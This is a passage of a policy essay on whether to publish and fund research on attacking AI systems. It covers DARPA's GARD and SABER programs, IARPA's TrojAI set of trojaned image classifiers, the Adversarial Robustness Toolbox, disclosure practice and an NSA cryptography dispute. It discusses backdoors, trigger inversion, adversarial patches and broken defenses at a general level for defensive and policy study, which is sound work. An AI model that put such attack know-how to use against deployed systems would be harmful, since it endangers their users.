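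Replacing a cipher can be slow too. On December 2, 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer methods, and suggested longer keys as a stopgap for systems that could not move yet. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that government agencies have until 2035 to finish the change. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later. The replacement ciphers do exist, and the agencies have a schedule for adopting them, but nobody has a comparable replacement for an image classifier that a printed patch can fool.

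The same episode shows that cryptography is less open than Draper's comparison suggests. Anthropic showed a different set of results to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them, and the discoveries behind the warning remain secret. The comparison is a good argument for letting people attack proposed defenses before anyone depends on them, which is mostly what GARD did, but a weaker one for publishing new attacks on systems already in use.

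### Weighing a toolkit and a set of trojaned models

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. For both groups, the benefit depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also depends on how many people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

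"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Its main examples are fake text and fake voices, which exploit people's trust in one another. The conclusion may not apply to attacks on AI models, which differ from these examples. The paper's framework also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress.

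The effect of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) on attackers depends heavily on what else was available. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who want to attack image classifiers, 10 can write the code themselves from published papers, 60 cannot reach a target whatever software they have, and 30 need a ready-made tool. If older toolkits would have served 24 of those 30, ART adds six attackers.

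If nobody had ever released an attack toolkit, there would be 30 fewer attackers. This larger number is closer to what Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to consider when deciding whether to publish, but the smaller one better measures what ART itself changed.

ART's defenses can also help attackers, who can run them on their own computers and adjust an attack until it succeeds. But developers can get more out of the toolbox than outsiders, because they have the model and permission to test it. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, warns that too many organizations are "oblivious" to the weaknesses of the AI they adopt. Demonstrating an attack could persuade these organizations to add a second sensor or keep the model out of a dangerous job, even if nobody can repair the model.

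Draper hoped that ART would also spread defenses. When a new attack appeared, the community would write a defense that everyone who used the toolbox could download. This could work for a filter that cleans up inputs. Adversarial training is harder to distribute because each owner has to retrain their model. Lohn and Hoffman report that OpenAI left a known bug in its language model GPT-3 because it wasn't serious enough to justify spending an estimated $4.6 million on retraining.

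ART probably helps defenders more than attackers when developers use it before they deploy a model, but it is more likely to help attackers against online services whose owners never test them.

TrojAI's first public training set, of 1,000 image classifiers, favors defenders more clearly. Attackers can use it to check what detectors miss, but it offers them little else. Reese and colleagues say that many of the early rounds used simple attacks, so the models wouldn't have taught an expert much.

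Open release helps defenders much more than attackers, because many detectors need a large set of example models and few university groups could easily train 1,000 of them just for comparison. Without the release, these groups might have had to wait a couple of years for a substitute. Other researchers released trojaned models for a competition in 2022, and Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition in which entrants had to identify triggers planted in a single public network.

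The benefit to defenders is limited because detectors often failed on unfamiliar models and removing a trojan remains unsolved. But a good detector would be easy to deploy, since a website that hosts models could scan each one before thousands of people download it.

The detectors themselves are riskier to publish than the dataset, because attackers can use trigger inversion on models that nobody has tampered with.

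### What restriction would have cost

An attacker who learns about a weakness that nobody can fix may be able to exploit it for years. DARPA and IARPA could have published their results without the code, or shared the tools only with approved researchers. Either policy would have kept the tools that are easiest to use away from the least skilled attackers, at least for a while.

Withholding ART might not have stopped attackers for long. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it worried about misuse. Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version, partly to show how easy it was. Copying most of ART's attacks would be even easier, because the methods are in published papers and many take only a few lines of mathematics.

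Restricting access would also have excluded useful people. Draper said that a key group of ART developers included IBM's team in Ireland, and that foreign universities could apply for GARD funding. TrojAI attracted fewer outsiders than its organizers wanted even though its training data was public. With restricted data, it would probably have attracted fewer still, leaving more of the testing to the teams that built the detectors and the government's own evaluators.

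The people who kept access would often work for agencies and contractors that also have offensive missions. The current dispute over cryptography shows why that worries outsiders, since the NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that possible rules for AI companies include security clearances for sensitive research and limits on customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and wanted a "first look" at later findings.

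Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry figures and independent experts say such controls would harm national security. The companies have a commercial reason to oppose limits, but the independent experts' opposition is harder to dismiss. Soghoian describes a problem that secrecy has already caused. Outside experts are guessing from hints because the government won't name the affected algorithms, and Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed and expensive upgrades.

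Soghoian also asks whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies did, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. People would have the same doubts about an agency that kept a private collection of attacks on AI. SABER is already closer to that arrangement than GARD was, because its contractors need permission to publish.

### Whom to tell about a flaw

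A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the vendor, allows time for a repair and then publishes, a practice called coordinated disclosure. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) points out that this practice fits machine learning poorly, partly because a flaw in a model has to be established statistically. One misread stop sign may be an ordinary error. If a sticker makes a model misread 60 stop signs out of 100, the model probably has a flaw, but somebody has to decide what error rate counts as one.

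Lohn and Hoffman add that a flaw may affect only one user, because some models adapt to the person using them. A picture that unlocks one phone through face recognition might fail on another phone of the same type. Since vendors often cannot fix the flaw, Lohn and Hoffman want researchers to inform users as well, so that users can decide how much to rely on the system.

They also recommended publishing more working attacks so that users could test their own models. They thought this was less risky than publishing attacks on ordinary software, because attacks on AI were unreliable outside the laboratory. That still reasonably describes most printed patches, but it describes attacks on language models less well now that adaptive attacks have beaten so many of those models' defenses. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks, advises researchers whose attacks also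 work on commercial models to consider contacting the companies before publishing.

Disclosure rules are difficult to enforce. Conferences can require researchers to explain how they disclosed a flaw, but *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) notes that many papers, particularly on attacks, appear online as preprints, which may not go through peer review.

A shared record of known flaws would help. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) considers giving machine-learning flaws the standard identification numbers that security teams use for software bugs. At least one such flaw, in an email filter from the company Proofpoint, already had a number. The filter revealed enough about its scores for outsiders to build a copy of its model.

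Governments must also decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret and use it. The United States has a formal procedure for this, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Lohn and Hoffman point out that American policy is based on the expectation that vendors will patch the flaws they learn about. Britain does not disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one of them would not make the software safe. This exception could justify keeping almost any weakness in AI secret.

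Suppose an agency finds a printed pattern that makes a popular free vision model overlook trucks. A foreign army uses the model in its drones, and American companies use it in delivery vehicles to avoid collisions. Publishing the pattern would warn both the companies and the army, but keeping it secret would leave American drivers exposed to anyone else who discovers it. The companies could add radar or switch to another model, so a warning would be useful even without a patch.

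This problem rarely arose in GARD, because most of its attacks were already public. It is more likely to arise in SABER, because its contractors are developing new attacks, some of which may also work on civilian vehicles.

### Researchers offered defense money

AI safety researchers can expect more offers of this kind. Reese and colleagues write that other DARPA and IARPA programs are looking to continue TrojAI's work. They also say some of TrojAI's methods can help find and fix safety flaws, which gives safety researchers a reason to be interested.

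Critics want researchers to ask who will benefit from their work. Albert and colleagues cite Phillip Rogaway's 2015 essay *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, which advised cryptographers to think twice about accepting military money. They argue that people who secure AI should find out how their customers will use it. For instance, they want companies to refuse to help authoritarian governments protect surveillance systems from protesters, and they want toolkits to record how people use them or shut down if they detect misuse.

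Those safeguards would be hard to apply to GARD's tools because an open-source project has no customer list, and anyone can delete a recording or shutdown feature from the code. Albert and colleagues admit that voluntary rules have done little to stop abuses of commercial spyware. Their criticism also means that working only on defenses doesn't settle the ethical question, because a stronger defense could protect surveillance systems or stop a loan applicant from extracting a lender's model to check it for racial bias.

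Attack researchers reply that people will trust bad defenses unless somebody breaks them. For example, the developers of a method called defensive distillation had reported that it cut attacks' success rate from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. In a 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner presented attacks that beat it every time, and they offered those attacks as a benchmark for future defenses.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) makes a similar case for publishing a weakness in one family of language models. It argues that determined attackers could find the weakness themselves, while secrecy would leave developers unaware of it. The paper says its code is for defensive research, but the code's MIT license allows almost any use, so the stated purpose is not binding.

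*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* argues that a survey of public attacks adds little for adversaries who would read dozens of papers anyway. This is true of experts, but a survey could help less capable attackers, who might read it and not the papers behind it.

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that simple methods, such as enlarging a picture with standard software, could defeat Glaze, the GARD-funded tool that artists use against imitation. Publishing the attack may have helped imitators, because artists could not take back pictures they had already posted. But keeping it secret would have led more artists to post work relying on protection that didn't work. Publication seems the better choice, because the methods were easy to find and artists could still decide whether to post new work.

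For a researcher considering an offer, the contract's terms may matter more than which agency funds the work. GARD's teams could publish their attacks and defenses, so developers anywhere could learn from them. A SABER contractor who finds a serious weakness may have to rely on the government to warn other people. Before signing, a researcher should ask who can block publication, who else will receive the results and whether anyone has the money to fix what the project finds.

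Universities did most of GARD's work, and if all of them had refused it, DARPA might have hired contractors who publish less. That is a reason for universities to accept work whose results will be public, but a much weaker reason to accept secret work on attacks, since their involvement would not make that research any more open.
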